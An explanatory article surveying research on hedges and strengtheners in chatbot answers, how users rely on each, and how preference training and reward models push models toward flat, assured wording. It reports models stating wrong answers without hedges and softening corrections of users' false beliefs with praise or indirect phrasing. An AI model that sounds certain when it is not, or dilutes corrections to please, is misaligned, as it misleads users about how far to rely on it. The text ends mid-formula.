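A chatbot's answer can sound more or less certain. A chatbot asked for the capital of Mauritania could reply "It's Nouakchott", "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott" or "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott". The first reply is a plain statement. The second contains a strengthener, which raises the stated certainty, and the third contains a hedge, which lowers it. All three name the same, correct city.

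*Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) sorts hedges and strengtheners by how they work. Some hedges blur the claim itself, as "about" does in "about 300 people". Others, such as "I think", weaken the speaker's commitment to it. A strengthener can assert certainty, as "undoubtedly" does, or take the claim for granted. "She realises the lease has expired" treats the expiry as fact, while "She believes the lease has expired" leaves it open. Mentioning a source can weaken or strengthen a claim, since "I heard" sounds weaker than "according to Wikipedia".

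Readers treat a plain statement, with no words about confidence, almost exactly like one that contains a strengthener.

### How much people rely on each kind of wording

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested this in late 2023 with 25 people in the United States, who each responded to 106 questions. Participants saw a question about the capital of a little-known country and the opening words of a reply from an imaginary AI agent called Marvin, such as "I think it's...". Because they never saw the city, they had little but the wording to go on when they chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later.

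| Marvin's opening words | Share who relied on Marvin |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "It is probable it's" | 24% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I know it's" | 100% |

On average, people relied on 89% of the replies with strengtheners, 86% of the plain statements and 10% of the hedged replies. This makes sense as a habit from ordinary conversation. A colleague who isn't sure when the bus leaves will usually say so, so if they simply say "ten past four", we assume they know. That assumption is unreliable when the speaker habitually leaves out hedges, whether or not it has grounds to be sure.

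The ranking of individual phrases is rough, because each percentage comes from 25 people. "I'm pretty sure it's" got 52% and "I'm pretty confident it's" got 84%, a difference of eight people. "It is probable" got a low figure even though a probable answer is more likely right than wrong, probably because participants could look things up without penalty and had no reason to settle for "probable". Someone in a hurry would probably accept more hedged answers than these people did.

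The researchers then turned the task into a game with feedback. Participants saw Marvin's whole answer. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and got no points for looking the answer up. There were 50 rounds, and half of Marvin's answers were wrong. Each of the three versions of the game had 25 new participants.

In the first version, Marvin used strengtheners only for right answers and hedges only for wrong ones. People learned this quickly, and after about 20 rounds they relied on 99% of the answers with strengtheners and about 1% of the hedged ones.

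In the second version, five of the first 20 answers were wrong but came with strengtheners, for example "I'm sure the capital of Vanuatu is Luganville". (It is Port Vila.) In those rounds people relied on 81% of the confident answers, although only 66% of them were right, and on 73% of the confident wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues call this overreliance, but relying on every confident answer was also the best strategy, because the wording gave players no way to tell which ones were wrong. Relying on an answer that is right two times in three gains a third of a point on average, and looking it up gains nothing.

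After these errors, Marvin's wording was accurate again for the remaining 30 rounds, but people still made the right decision in only 86% of them. In the third version of the game, Marvin had instead hedged five right answers early on, and those players made the right decision in 98% of the later rounds. People who had seen confident errors also relied on hedged answers slightly more often (9%, against 3% in the comparison the researchers give), although every hedged answer in their version was wrong. A few confident errors seem to have made them doubt that the wording meant anything. The groups were small, though, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove people who weren't trying, which may also have removed some who were trying but got confused.

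### The same phrases in other languages

Speakers of other languages may interpret these phrases differently. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave a similar task to bilingual people, 45 for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 questions in English and 30 in the other language, again with only the opening words of the reply. The phrases came from replies language models had written in each language.

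The researchers also measured how often models are wrong when they sound certain. They put 7,494 exam questions in each language to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with examples of how to state its certainty. The last row of the table is the product of the first two, an estimate of how often an answer with a strengthener would be wrong and a reader would still rely on it, assuming that readers rely on right and wrong answers equally often.

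| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on a reply with a strengthener | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's answers with a strengthener were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Estimated overreliance | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The Japanese figure is the worst, at about 1.6 times the English one. The same bilingual people relied more on Japanese replies than on English ones, whether the wording was strong, moderate or hedged. Linguists have found that Japanese speakers hedge routinely, so a Japanese hedge may be more a courtesy than a warning. GPT-4o also hedged 59% of its Japanese answers, but hedges do little to protect readers who discount them.

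The estimate covers only answers that contain a strengthener, and GPT-4o didn't use strengtheners equally often in every language. They appeared in 42% of its English answers and 53% of its German ones. In Japanese the share can't have been above 41%, since 59% of answers were hedged. As a share of all answers, the estimates are 3.1% for English, 5.1% for German and at most 4.8% for Japanese, so Japanese no longer stands out from German. Neither calculation counts the wrong hedged answers that Japanese readers also sometimes rely on. Even so, a developer can't translate a chatbot's hedges word for word and expect them to have the same effect.

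Rathi and colleagues also report that people relied on plain statements even more than on strengtheners. The finding about plain statements matters more for everyday use, since model answers rarely indicate certainty unless a prompt asks for it.

### Tone and errors in reasoning

Participants in these tests saw little apart from the tone. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) instead changed the tone of a whole argument that readers could check. They showed each of 800 people in the United States one case, with a picture, a short description of a social situation, an AI's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, introduced a contradiction or added an invented detail.

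They then changed a few words to vary the tone. The hedged version used words such as "might" and "perhaps", the neutral one "likely" and "suggests", and the confident one "definitely" and "without doubt". The versions differed in length by only 1.5 tokens on average, so length can't explain the results. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

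| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny, and the share of people reporting an error did fall from 50% to 41% when the reasoning sounded sure. But these figures seem to include people who saw sound reasoning. Across all tones, 16% of people reported an error in sound reasoning, 39% when a step was missing, 69% when there was a contradiction and 66% when a detail was invented. The three flawed kinds average 58%, well above every figure in the table, while all four kinds average 48%, which roughly matches the table. Some of the drop could therefore come from people reporting fewer errors in sound reasoning. These averages don't show whether the confident tone made people worse at telling flawed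 reasoning from sound.

People overlooked more errors when the tone was confident, and although the study found no clear rise in trust, there may well have been one that it was too small to detect. Among people who saw flawed reasoning, those who reported an error gave an average trust rating of 1.99, and those who didn't gave 3.12. If the confident tone works only by leading ten more people in every hundred to miss an error, it should raise average trust by about 0.1 × 1.13, or 0.11 points. The actual difference between the hedged and confident versions was 0.14, close to that estimate.

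Tone had far less influence here than in the Irvine experiments, where readers knew little about the subjects and could compare all three levels of certainty. Park's participants saw one case each and usually had their own opinion about it. When the AI's verdict went against the accepted answer, 27% of people reported an error in sound reasoning, compared with 4% when the verdict matched it. Many seem to have judged the reasoning by whether they liked the conclusion, which reduced the effect of tone.

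### How raters reward assertiveness

Models learn much of their manner from preference training, so it matters how raters judge assertive answers. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied raters who were asked to find mistakes. Five language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers for the study. Hidden instructions asked for either a cautious, uncertain reply, as if the model were unfamiliar with the topic, or an authoritative, persuasive one. A baseline version had no instruction about tone, and two more versions varied how complex the language was.

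Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 of these texts and were instructed to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. Because a change of tone could also change how many errors a model makes, the three researchers checked a subset of 300 themselves. The table leaves out replies in which the model refused to answer.

| Tone | Texts with a factual error, by crowdworkers' count | By the researchers' count | Crowdworkers' count as a share of the researchers' |
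|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive texts, where the researchers found the most. A developer who relied on the crowdworkers' error counts would have ranked the three versions backwards.

The researchers' figures come from about 60 texts for each version, and the gap between 20.3% and 24.6% is roughly two texts, so the data don't show that assertive texts really contain more errors. The cautious texts probably did have fewer, because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims. Hosking and colleagues also admit that their checks aren't strictly unbiased, and they knew what they were looking for. Even so, only a very large mistake in the checking could turn 24.6% into 2.2%.

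Complex language had no such effect on the crowdworkers' counts of factual errors, although it did make texts seem somewhat more assertive.

Errors that raters notice may not count for much either. In a separate part of the study, one group scored 900 texts overall and another marked the errors in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Overall scores also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68 across the main set of texts). The researchers point out that the influence could run in either direction, since raters may also judge a good answer to be more assertive.

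To see how training on such ratings affects answers, Hosking and colleagues compared Llama 2 13B, a Meta model, with Command 52B from Cohere, where two of the three researchers worked. Cohere fine-tuned Command on preference scores. Meta went further and trained Llama against a reward model, which can amplify raters' tastes. When the two models' answers were rated equally good, Llama's were more assertive. The researchers rightly call this evidence preliminary, since the models also differed in size, data and developer.

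### Where the dislike of hedges came from

In their 2024 paper, Zhou and colleagues compared versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's Llama 2 from before and after preference training. The models used more hedges than strengtheners before the training, and the reverse was true afterward.

They also tested nine chatbots and models that were publicly available in 2023, asking each one 284 exam questions with 49 different prompts. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of answers expressed any certainty or doubt. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, a statement of certainty or both, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed doubt. The answers that expressed certainty were wrong 47% of the time.

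The researchers then examined a reward model that the open-source project OpenAssistant had published, along with the human preference data behind it. They had the reward model score replies to a question about a capital city, each built from one of 30 common phrases. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

| Wording | People who relied on it | Reward model's average score |
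|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 86% | 4.03 |
| Strengthener | 89% | 0.82 |
| Hedge | 10% | −1.86 |

The raters' own preferences were much milder. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts they rejected and 4.47% of those they chose, while strengtheners appeared in 2.95% of rejected texts and 2.72% of chosen ones. In paired comparisons, raters picked hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than text with strengtheners. Overall, they slightly disliked hedges, didn't favour strengtheners, and slightly preferred answers with neither.

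Somewhere between the raters and the reward model, a slight dislike became a strong one. The usual formula for reward models turns a difference in scores into a predicted choice. The average gap between plain and hedged wording was 4.03 + 1.86 = 5.89, and

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-5.89}}\approx 0.997$$

This means a rater choosing between two such replies would pick the plain one 99.7% of the time. The raters' real preference was much weaker. The calculation is only illustrative, because the replies were short phrases rather than full answers, and a reward model can give odd scores to text unlike its training data. But training a chatbot on these scores would have strongly rewarded it for dropping every "I think".

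This training would also have discouraged phrases like "I'm certain", since strengtheners scored more than three points below plain statements. A model trained this way should end up stating things flatly, a tone readers already take as confident.

### Newer reward models and newer chatbots

The models in both papers date from 2023, so developers have had time to correct the problem. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) checked whether they have by testing five openly available reward models, including the OpenAssistant model and one that led a public ranking at the time. The researchers took right and wrong answers to questions on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and worded each one both directly ("The answer is...") and with a hedge ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...").

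A good reward model should score a direct right answer highest, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer lowest. All five reward models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged ones. Their accuracy in picking the right answer also fell by 22.6% on average when that answer was hedged. Several of the newer models penalise long answers, so developers have evidently worked on the better-known bias towards length, but the bias against hedging remains.

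The bias turned out to be fairly easy to remove. A reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$, and computes the score from that list. Fein and colleagues averaged the lists for hedged answers and for direct answers, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction, $\mathbf{p}$, in which hedging moves the list. They then subtracted whatever part of each new list lay along that direction:

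$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}}=\mathbf{h}-(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

After the change, the reward models scored direct wording higher on questions where they could already pick the right answer, and hedged wording higher on questions where they couldn't. They must therefore have contained some information about which questions they were likely to get wrong, but a general bias against hedges had masked it. Their accuracy on a standard test didn't fall significantly. The study didn't train a chatbot with the corrected reward models, so we don't know whether one would hedge in the right places. Commercial developers' reward models are private and may be better or worse than these.

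In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five recent models with downloadable weights, including Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, without asking them to state their certainty. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge (61% to 83%, depending on the model). Only 2.1% used a strengthener such as "definitely". The other 73.2% were plain statements or had a mild qualifier such as "generally", which the researchers counted together. This is what one would expect if models were rewarded for flat statements.

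The models kept this tone even when they couldn't have known the answer. The researchers also asked each question with its subject removed, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" A person would ask which chief. The models asked for the missing information or declined to answer in 33.7% of cases, and otherwise picked a subject and answered. Of 471 such answers, only 27 mentioned the missing information or stated the model's assumption. The researchers had told the models to be accurate and concise, and the instruction to be concise may have discouraged a few hedges, but asking "Which chief?" would also have been concise.

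Newer models do hedge when a prompt invites it. Park and colleagues asked six models, among them GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to reason about moral scenarios, and two of the three prompts told them to state their certainty. Strengtheners appeared in roughly 35% to 50% of the replies and hedges in 24% to 48%, so the ranges largely overlap, though strengtheners were still more common. Users can therefore partly change the default assured tone by asking, although most won't think to.

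### When the assured answer is right

An assured tone helps when the answer is correct, because readers get the information quickly and act on it. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) had 98 people judge whether 40 claims were true. After a first guess, participants could ask for advice and then change their answer. The advice came in eight styles. One, which the researchers call Oracle, simply stated the most important evidence. Given the claim that the series *How I Met Your Mother* is set in Los Angeles, an Oracle adviser would say that it follows a group of friends in Manhattan. Advisers using other styles explained the reasoning step by step, asked questions, wandered into side issues or tried to mislead.

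Accuracy rose from 56% before advice to 72% after it. Sabouri and colleagues are inconsistent about which style helped most. They attribute the largest gain, about 22 points, to the step-by-step explanation in one passage and to Oracle in another. Both styles did well, and Oracle took people the least time.

People ranked Oracle in the middle, though, level with three other styles. Their favourite was Alternative Framing, which surrounded the relevant fact with side details. It raised accuracy by about 10 points, but the gain wasn't statistically significant. Training a chatbot on these preferences would have moved it away from the advice that helped most. People agreed that they disliked advice that ended in questions. Socratic questioning took them 18 seconds longer per claim than Oracle and didn't make them more accurate.

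Both Oracle and the favourite used flat, assured sentences, so the rankings don't show that people object to an assured tone. The two styles differed in how directly they gave the evidence. People's confidence rose after all eight styles, including the ones that didn't improve their answers.

The comparison between styles has other weaknesses. Each style had its own five claims, which were the same for everyone, so a style could look good because its claims were easy. The styles also differed in content as well as tone. And 26 of the 40 claims were false, so any style that made people more suspicious would have raised their scores without helping them tell true from false. That may be why people did better after advice containing absurd details, such as a baseball player who played underwater ping-pong.

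Oracle also had an advantage that no chatbot has, since its evidence came from the dataset's own answer key and was always right. A chatbot that is only mostly right raises a harder question, which is how often it has to be right before readers are better off taking its flat statements at face value. Suppose it is right with probability $p$. Relying on a right answer saves the reader the trouble of looking it up, and relying on a wrong one costs $c$ times as much as that trouble. Relying on every answer is then better than looking every answer up if

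$$p-(1-p)\,c>0,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad c<\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In the game with Marvin, a wrong answer lost as much as a right one gained, so $c$ was 1 and relying on the answers gave a net gain whenever more than half of them were right. For relying to give a net gain, $c$ must be below 9 at 90% accuracy, below 19 at 95% and below 99 at 99%.

A chatbot that is right 95% of the time may as well state a film's release year flatly, because a mistake would do almost no harm. But a mistake about the dose of a medicine could easily do thousands of times more harm than the trouble of calling a pharmacist, so a flat statement would mislead readers about how much to rely on the answer, even if the chatbot is right 99% of the time. Better models make the assured tone harmless for more questions, but the remaining ones are those where an error does the most damage.

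## What happens when a chatbot says it is not sure

Medical mistakes can be costly, so medical questions are a good test of whether a hedge makes people more careful. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, used them in an experiment that later researchers have built on. (Three of the team, Kim, Liao and Vaughan, later worked on the Theta experiment on explanations and sources.)

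In September 2023, researchers randomly assigned 404 people in the United States to four groups and asked each person eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether the FDA, the US drug regulator, has approved spironolactone for treating acne (it has not). Participants could look things up as they would at home. One group had no AI. The other three saw an answer to each question from "AI system A", a fictional search assistant whose answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. The researchers picked the questions so that four of the AI's answers were right and four were wrong.

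One of the three groups with AI read answers without hedges. For the other two, half the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems like...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like..."). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The percentages below are estimates from statistical models that account for differences between people and between questions.

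| | No hedges | "I'm not sure, but" | "It's not clear, but" | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | |
| Did their own internet search | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |

People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often, were less confident in its answers and got more questions right than people who saw no hedges. Impersonal hedges moved all three measures in the same direction, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

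Even the first-person hedge only brought people back to about the accuracy of those who had no AI (72.8% against 74.2%). People without AI were quicker, taking 1.57 minutes per question against 2.13 for people who saw unhedged answers. Real assistants are right much more than half the time, so the experiment doesn't show that people are better off without them. A hedge seems to push people part of the way back towards what they would have done without the chatbot, which in this experiment was a web search that served them fairly well.

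### Wrong answers and right answers

The researchers then separated the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main results. The table shows how often people answered correctly.

| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| No hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| "I'm not sure, but" | 90.2% | 47.8% |
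| "It's not clear, but" | 88.7% | 40.1% |

Hedges reduced overreliance without any visible increase in underreliance, though people who saw the AI's wrong answers still did much worse than people who never saw them. Compared with having no AI, people who read unhedged answers gained 10.6 points when the AI was right and lost 31.7 when it was wrong. If $G$ is the gain and $L$ the loss, the AI helps overall when the share of its answers that are right exceeds

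$$p^{*}=\frac{L}{G+L}$$

which is 31.7 / 42.3, or about 75%. For people who saw first-person hedges, the same calculation gives 16.9 / 29.2, or about 58%. Hedges therefore lowered the accuracy that the assistant needed to be worth consulting, assuming that people would treat the hedges in the same way if the assistant were right more often.

Within each group, people did better when a wrong answer was hedged but worse when a right one was. With first-person hedges, the share of people who got the question right rose from 43.6% to 52.0% when the chatbot was wrong and fell from 92.9% to 89.2% when it was right. (The article gives 92.2% instead of 92.9% in another place.) At these rates, hedging randomly chosen answers would do more good than harm only if the chatbot was right less than about 70% of the time. Impersonal hedges raised accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% on wrong answers and cut it from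 94.8% to 83.1% on right ones, so the limit for them is about 57%. Most current chatbots do better than that on everyday questions, so hedging their answers at random would probably make users less accurate. Developers have to put hedges mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong.

The hedges may have reduced agreement partly because they removed a direct "Yes" or "No". Each unhedged answer began with one of these words, and the hedge replaced it. One question asked whether deep vein thrombosis is a common side effect of Ocella, a contraceptive pill. The unhedged answer began "Yes" and went on to call it a serious side effect. The hedged answer only suggested that it was a serious side effect, so someone could believe all of it and still correctly answer no.

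Several of the wrong answers also contained clues that could help a careful reader spot the error. When asked whether Benadryl has more antihistamine than Rhinocort, the AI said no, then explained that Benadryl contains an antihistamine and Rhinocort contains a steroid. A reader doesn't need medical training to see that the explanation contradicts the answer. A hedge could help here by making people read the answer again, but it would help less when the error is consistent with the rest of the text.

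### First-person and impersonal hedges

Over the whole experiment, only the first-person hedge significantly affected agreement. But when the researchers compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group, the impersonal hedge had the larger effect.

| | Agreed with unhedged answers | Agreed with hedged answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group with first-person hedges | 79.5% | 73.4% | 6.1 points (not significant) |
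| Group with impersonal hedges | 84.7% | 70.9% | 13.8 points (significant) |

People who never saw a hedge agreed with 80.9% of answers. Those who saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear", agreed with hedged answers 10 points less often than that, but with unhedged answers about 4 points more often, perhaps because they took the absence of a hedge as a good sign. The group's average therefore understated the hedge's effect. Among people who saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure", agreement was below 80.9% for both hedged and unhedged answers. The impersonal hedge may have made people doubt one answer, while the first-person hedge may have made them somewhat doubtful of the assistant.

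Participants' answers afterwards fit this reading. The researchers asked the 186 people who had seen hedges why they thought the AI expressed uncertainty. In the first-person group, 20.7% blamed the AI's own limitations, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question (51.5% against 41.3%). The first-person group was also less willing to use the system in future, scoring 2.91 on a 5-point scale, against 3.25 for people who saw no hedges and 3.36 for the impersonal group. One person found the AI "very non-committal" and so didn't feel able to trust it.

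If that is right, the better wording depends on where the hedges fall. If they fall at random, as they did here, general suspicion is useful because half the answers are wrong. If they fall mostly on errors, a developer would want people to treat hedged and unhedged answers as differently as possible, and the impersonal wording produced a larger difference. But this is a guess from estimates with wide margins of error. The two hedged groups had only 92 and 94 people, and they did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. Small changes in wording might matter, so a developer should test them on users.

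Most people understood the hedges roughly as intended. Of the 186 people, 102 thought the AI had trouble answering that question, for instance because it had found unreliable or conflicting information. Five thought it was encouraging them to check. A few were more cynical and suggested that it was hedging to seem human, protect its credibility or avoid blame. About one in ten said they hadn't noticed any hedges.

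Hedges also led some people to check the answers. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. In a 2025 pilot study, Sohn, Hong and Park found that people checked citations more when the answer expressed uncertainty and were less likely to adopt answers whose citations didn't support them. The pilot had only six participants, so a larger study would be needed to confirm these findings.

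Checking matters because it gives people something better to rely on when they doubt an answer, which the Irvine participants lacked. The yes-or-no format also helped Kim's participants, since anyone who rejects a wrong "yes" is right.

### How strong a hedge should be

"I'm not sure" is a fairly strong hedge, and a chatbot could say "probably" or "I think" instead. In *Confronting verbalized uncertainty* (2025), Xu, Song and Lee had 156 people play Codenames, a game of matching one-word clues to words on a board, with help from a language model that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Medium uncertainty produced the most trust, the most satisfaction and the best performance, whether the model's suggestions were more or less accurate.

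The result looks different from the one at Irvine, where readers' confidence in an answer rose at each step from "not sure" to "sure". But the two experiments measured different things. At Irvine, people estimated the chance that an answer was right, and they naturally gave more certain answers a higher chance. In Codenames, players can judge for themselves whether a word fits the clue, so a slightly uncertain suggestion may get them to think about it without putting them off.

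Medium uncertainty helped people play better, which is good. But people also trusted the assistant most in that tone at every level of accuracy, and this doesn't help them trust a less accurate assistant less, as they should. The groups were also small, since three levels of uncertainty and at least two levels of accuracy leave no more than about 26 people for each combination.

The meaning of "medium" is also unclear. One of the researchers describes the medium level as "expressed in plain text", which may mean that it contained no words about confidence. If so, a plain statement did better in the experiment than either a strengthener or a hedge, and the lesson for developers would be to state answers plainly rather than to hedge a little.

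### Numbers, bars and highlighted words

People generally find it easier and more natural to express doubt in words than in numbers, but words are vague. One reader may take "not sure" to mean a 60% chance and another a 30% chance. A percentage avoids that problem, and a chatbot can give a separate one for each part of an answer.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with a design much like Kim's. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions along with answers from GPT-4o mini, four of which were right. One group saw no information about uncertainty. A second saw a single score for the whole answer, shown as a bar. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. A fourth saw individual words highlighted in red, with darker red for more uncertainty.

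The researchers calculated the score for each word from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in it. For a word made of $k$ tokens with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_k$, the formula is

$$u=1-\exp\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln p_i\right)$$

If a word has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 1, its uncertainty is about 0.23. However, when both "often" and "usually" would fit, the model will give a low probability to whichever it picks, even if it is confident about the fact. If the model is confidently wrong, its wrong words will not be highlighted.

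People who saw highlighted words agreed with the AI more than people who saw no uncertainty information, although half of its answers were wrong. They may have assumed the unmarked words were safe, or the detail may have made the whole system look rigorous. The overall score and the diagram didn't raise agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. The diagram also led people to search the internet less and open fewer links, perhaps because a diagram of arguments looks as if somebody has already done the checking. The verbal hedge in Kim's experiment had the opposite effect. None of the three displays reliably made people more accurate.

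Kellij and Kerstholt also tried using numbers and colours to show uncertainty in their Dutch experiment, in which people watched a video of a first responder asking a chatbot about a building on fire. Some participants got no information about the chatbot's reliability. Some were told that it was right about 75% of the time. Others were told this and also saw its statements in dark blue if it was about 75% certain of them and in light blue if it was about 25% certain. Average trust was between 4.7 and 5 on a 7-point scale in every group, and the uncertainty information had no significant effect (p = 0.072).

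The study couldn't clearly show whether the colours worked. Participants rated their trust in the chatbot as a whole, so someone who believed the dark blue statements and doubted the light blue ones could give the same rating as someone who ignored the colours. The 75% figure may also have told participants little new. Those who hadn't seen it guessed that the chatbot was about 69% reliable, and those who had seen it put the reliability at about 70%.

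### One notice for every answer

Most chatbots rely on a general notice, such as the warning under ChatGPT that it can make mistakes. In Kim's experiment, everyone with access to the AI first read a longer warning that its answers might be "inaccurate, incomplete, and inconsistent, even when they sound convincing". Those who saw no hedges in the answers still went along with the AI on 67% of the questions it got wrong. First-person hedges lowered that to 52%, and impersonal ones to 60%, so a hedge on an individual answer can have an effect that a general notice doesn't.

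In a study published in 2026, researchers in Germany tested a general notice on its own. They asked 508 adults to imagine that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles, then showed them a conversation between a user and a chatbot called ChatAI. Half of the participants had first read a notice that the origin of the chatbot's data was unknown and that its answers might be of poor quality. The notice did not significantly change how trustworthy they found the chatbot (p = 0.114) or how credible they found the information (p = 0.152). Participants who had read it rated the chatbot as slightly less objective, but the difference was below the threshold the researchers had set beforehand for a meaningful effect.

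The effect on trustworthiness was about 0.14 of a standard deviation, but the experiment was likely to detect only effects of about 0.3 or more, so a small effect is still possible. Participants' general attitude to chatbots mattered far more than the notice. Everything the chatbot said about sunscreen was correct, so if the notice had made people doubt it, they would have been relying on it too little.

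One explanation for the weak effect is that people don't take in such notices. In the sunscreen study, 55% of participants failed a check of whether they remembered what they had been told about the chatbot's data. In the Dutch experiment, only 51% of those who read that the chatbot was right about 75% of the time remembered receiving any information about its reliability. Inattention can't fully explain the weak effect, though, because the German researchers got much the same result when they excluded people who failed the check.

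General warnings sometimes work. Zhou, Tu and colleagues found that cards about health chatbots lowered trust, though the cards explained specific risks and so gave people more information than a one-line warning. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about a model's limitations reduced excessive trust.

### When the caution is in a correction

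Sometimes the mistake is the user's. A student who thinks sunspot numbers peak every hundred years (they peak about every eleven) might ask a chatbot for search terms on the subject without asking whether the claim is true. The chatbot could say "That's false" or that the idea "needs a minor adjustment".

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested how seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, respond to false statements in five languages. The prompts came from a student preparing for an exam or a professor looking for academic papers. The models pushed back in 65.3% of their answers, but usually fewer than half of those answers stated explicitly that the user was wrong. The others used indirect phrases, such as "an oversimplification". In 29.4% of all answers, the model mixed pushback with praise or agreement, and the agreement usually came first. Models also pushed back less when the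 user said the false statement came from a textbook rather than a friend.

To test whether readers understood the message, the researchers ran an experiment with 300 people, 100 each for English, German and Chinese. Each person rated the accuracy of five false statements on a 5-point scale, read a model's answer to a student who had made the statement, and then rated it again. To hide the purpose of the experiment, the researchers asked participants to pick out the best search terms in each answer. Depending on the group, the answers only agreed with the student, agreed and then pushed back indirectly, only pushed back indirectly, or explicitly said that the statement was wrong.

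Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably changed people's beliefs in the right direction. After indirect pushback, English speakers rated the false statement inaccurate 28.7% of the time and German speakers 28.6%. After explicit refutation, the figures were 46.7% and 43.8%, still less than half.

One reason is that corrections are easy to miss. The models' answers to these requests averaged about 47 lines, and only two or three contained pushback. People who were looking for search terms had little reason to read the rest of the answer closely. A real student would be in much the same position.

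Softer wording is also weaker evidence that a statement is false, because models use it about true statements too. As an invented example, suppose a student thinks there is a 70% chance that a claim is true. A chatbot says "that's false" in response to 40% of false claims and 2% of true ones, and "that's an oversimplification" in response to 30% of false claims and 15% of true ones. By Bayes' theorem, a student who reads "that's false" should lower the 70% to about 10%. One who reads "that's an oversimplification" should lower it only to about 54%, and so could read carefully, reason well and still think the claim is probably true.

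A hedge makes people rely less on the chatbot and more on whatever they would have believed or done otherwise, so the same hedge can protect one user and mislead another. In Kim's experiment, the alternative was a web search, but for a student with a misconception, it is the misconception. If a chatbot has high confidence that the user is wrong but hedges to be polite, the user gets the same signal as when its confidence is low.

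The experiment has some weaknesses. The explicit answers contained several refutations, while the indirect ones had at most two lines of pushback, so part of the difference may come from the amount of pushback and not its directness. The researchers also used real model answers, which differed in more than tone. Because every statement was false, the experiment couldn't measure how often a blunt chatbot would talk people out of something true.

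Chinese speakers didn't follow the pattern. Only answers that agreed first and then pushed back indirectly significantly changed their beliefs in the right direction. Chinese speakers may read indirect criticism differently, as Japanese readers seem to do with hedges. But there were only about 25 people for each kind of answer in each language, the statements differed between languages, and the Chinese speakers had more education on average. The result could also be due to chance or to these differences.

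When researchers made each model begin its answer with "Wait a minute", the models pushed back more often. In English, some did so as often as when a user asked outright whether a statement was true. The change also reduced praise and indirect wording, but it led the models to push back against some true statements too.

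## Whether hedges fall on the answers that are wrong

Kim and colleagues placed hedges at random, but a chatbot could try to hedge only the answers it is likely to get wrong. How accurately it must identify those answers depends on how often it is right overall.

Let $a$ be the share of a chatbot's answers that are right, $h$ the share of its wrong answers that it hedges, and $f$ the share of its right answers that it hedges. Let $d_w$ be the fall in acceptance that a hedge causes on a wrong answer, and $d_r$ the fall it causes on a right one. If accepting a wrong answer is exactly as bad as rejecting a right one, the average gain per answer is

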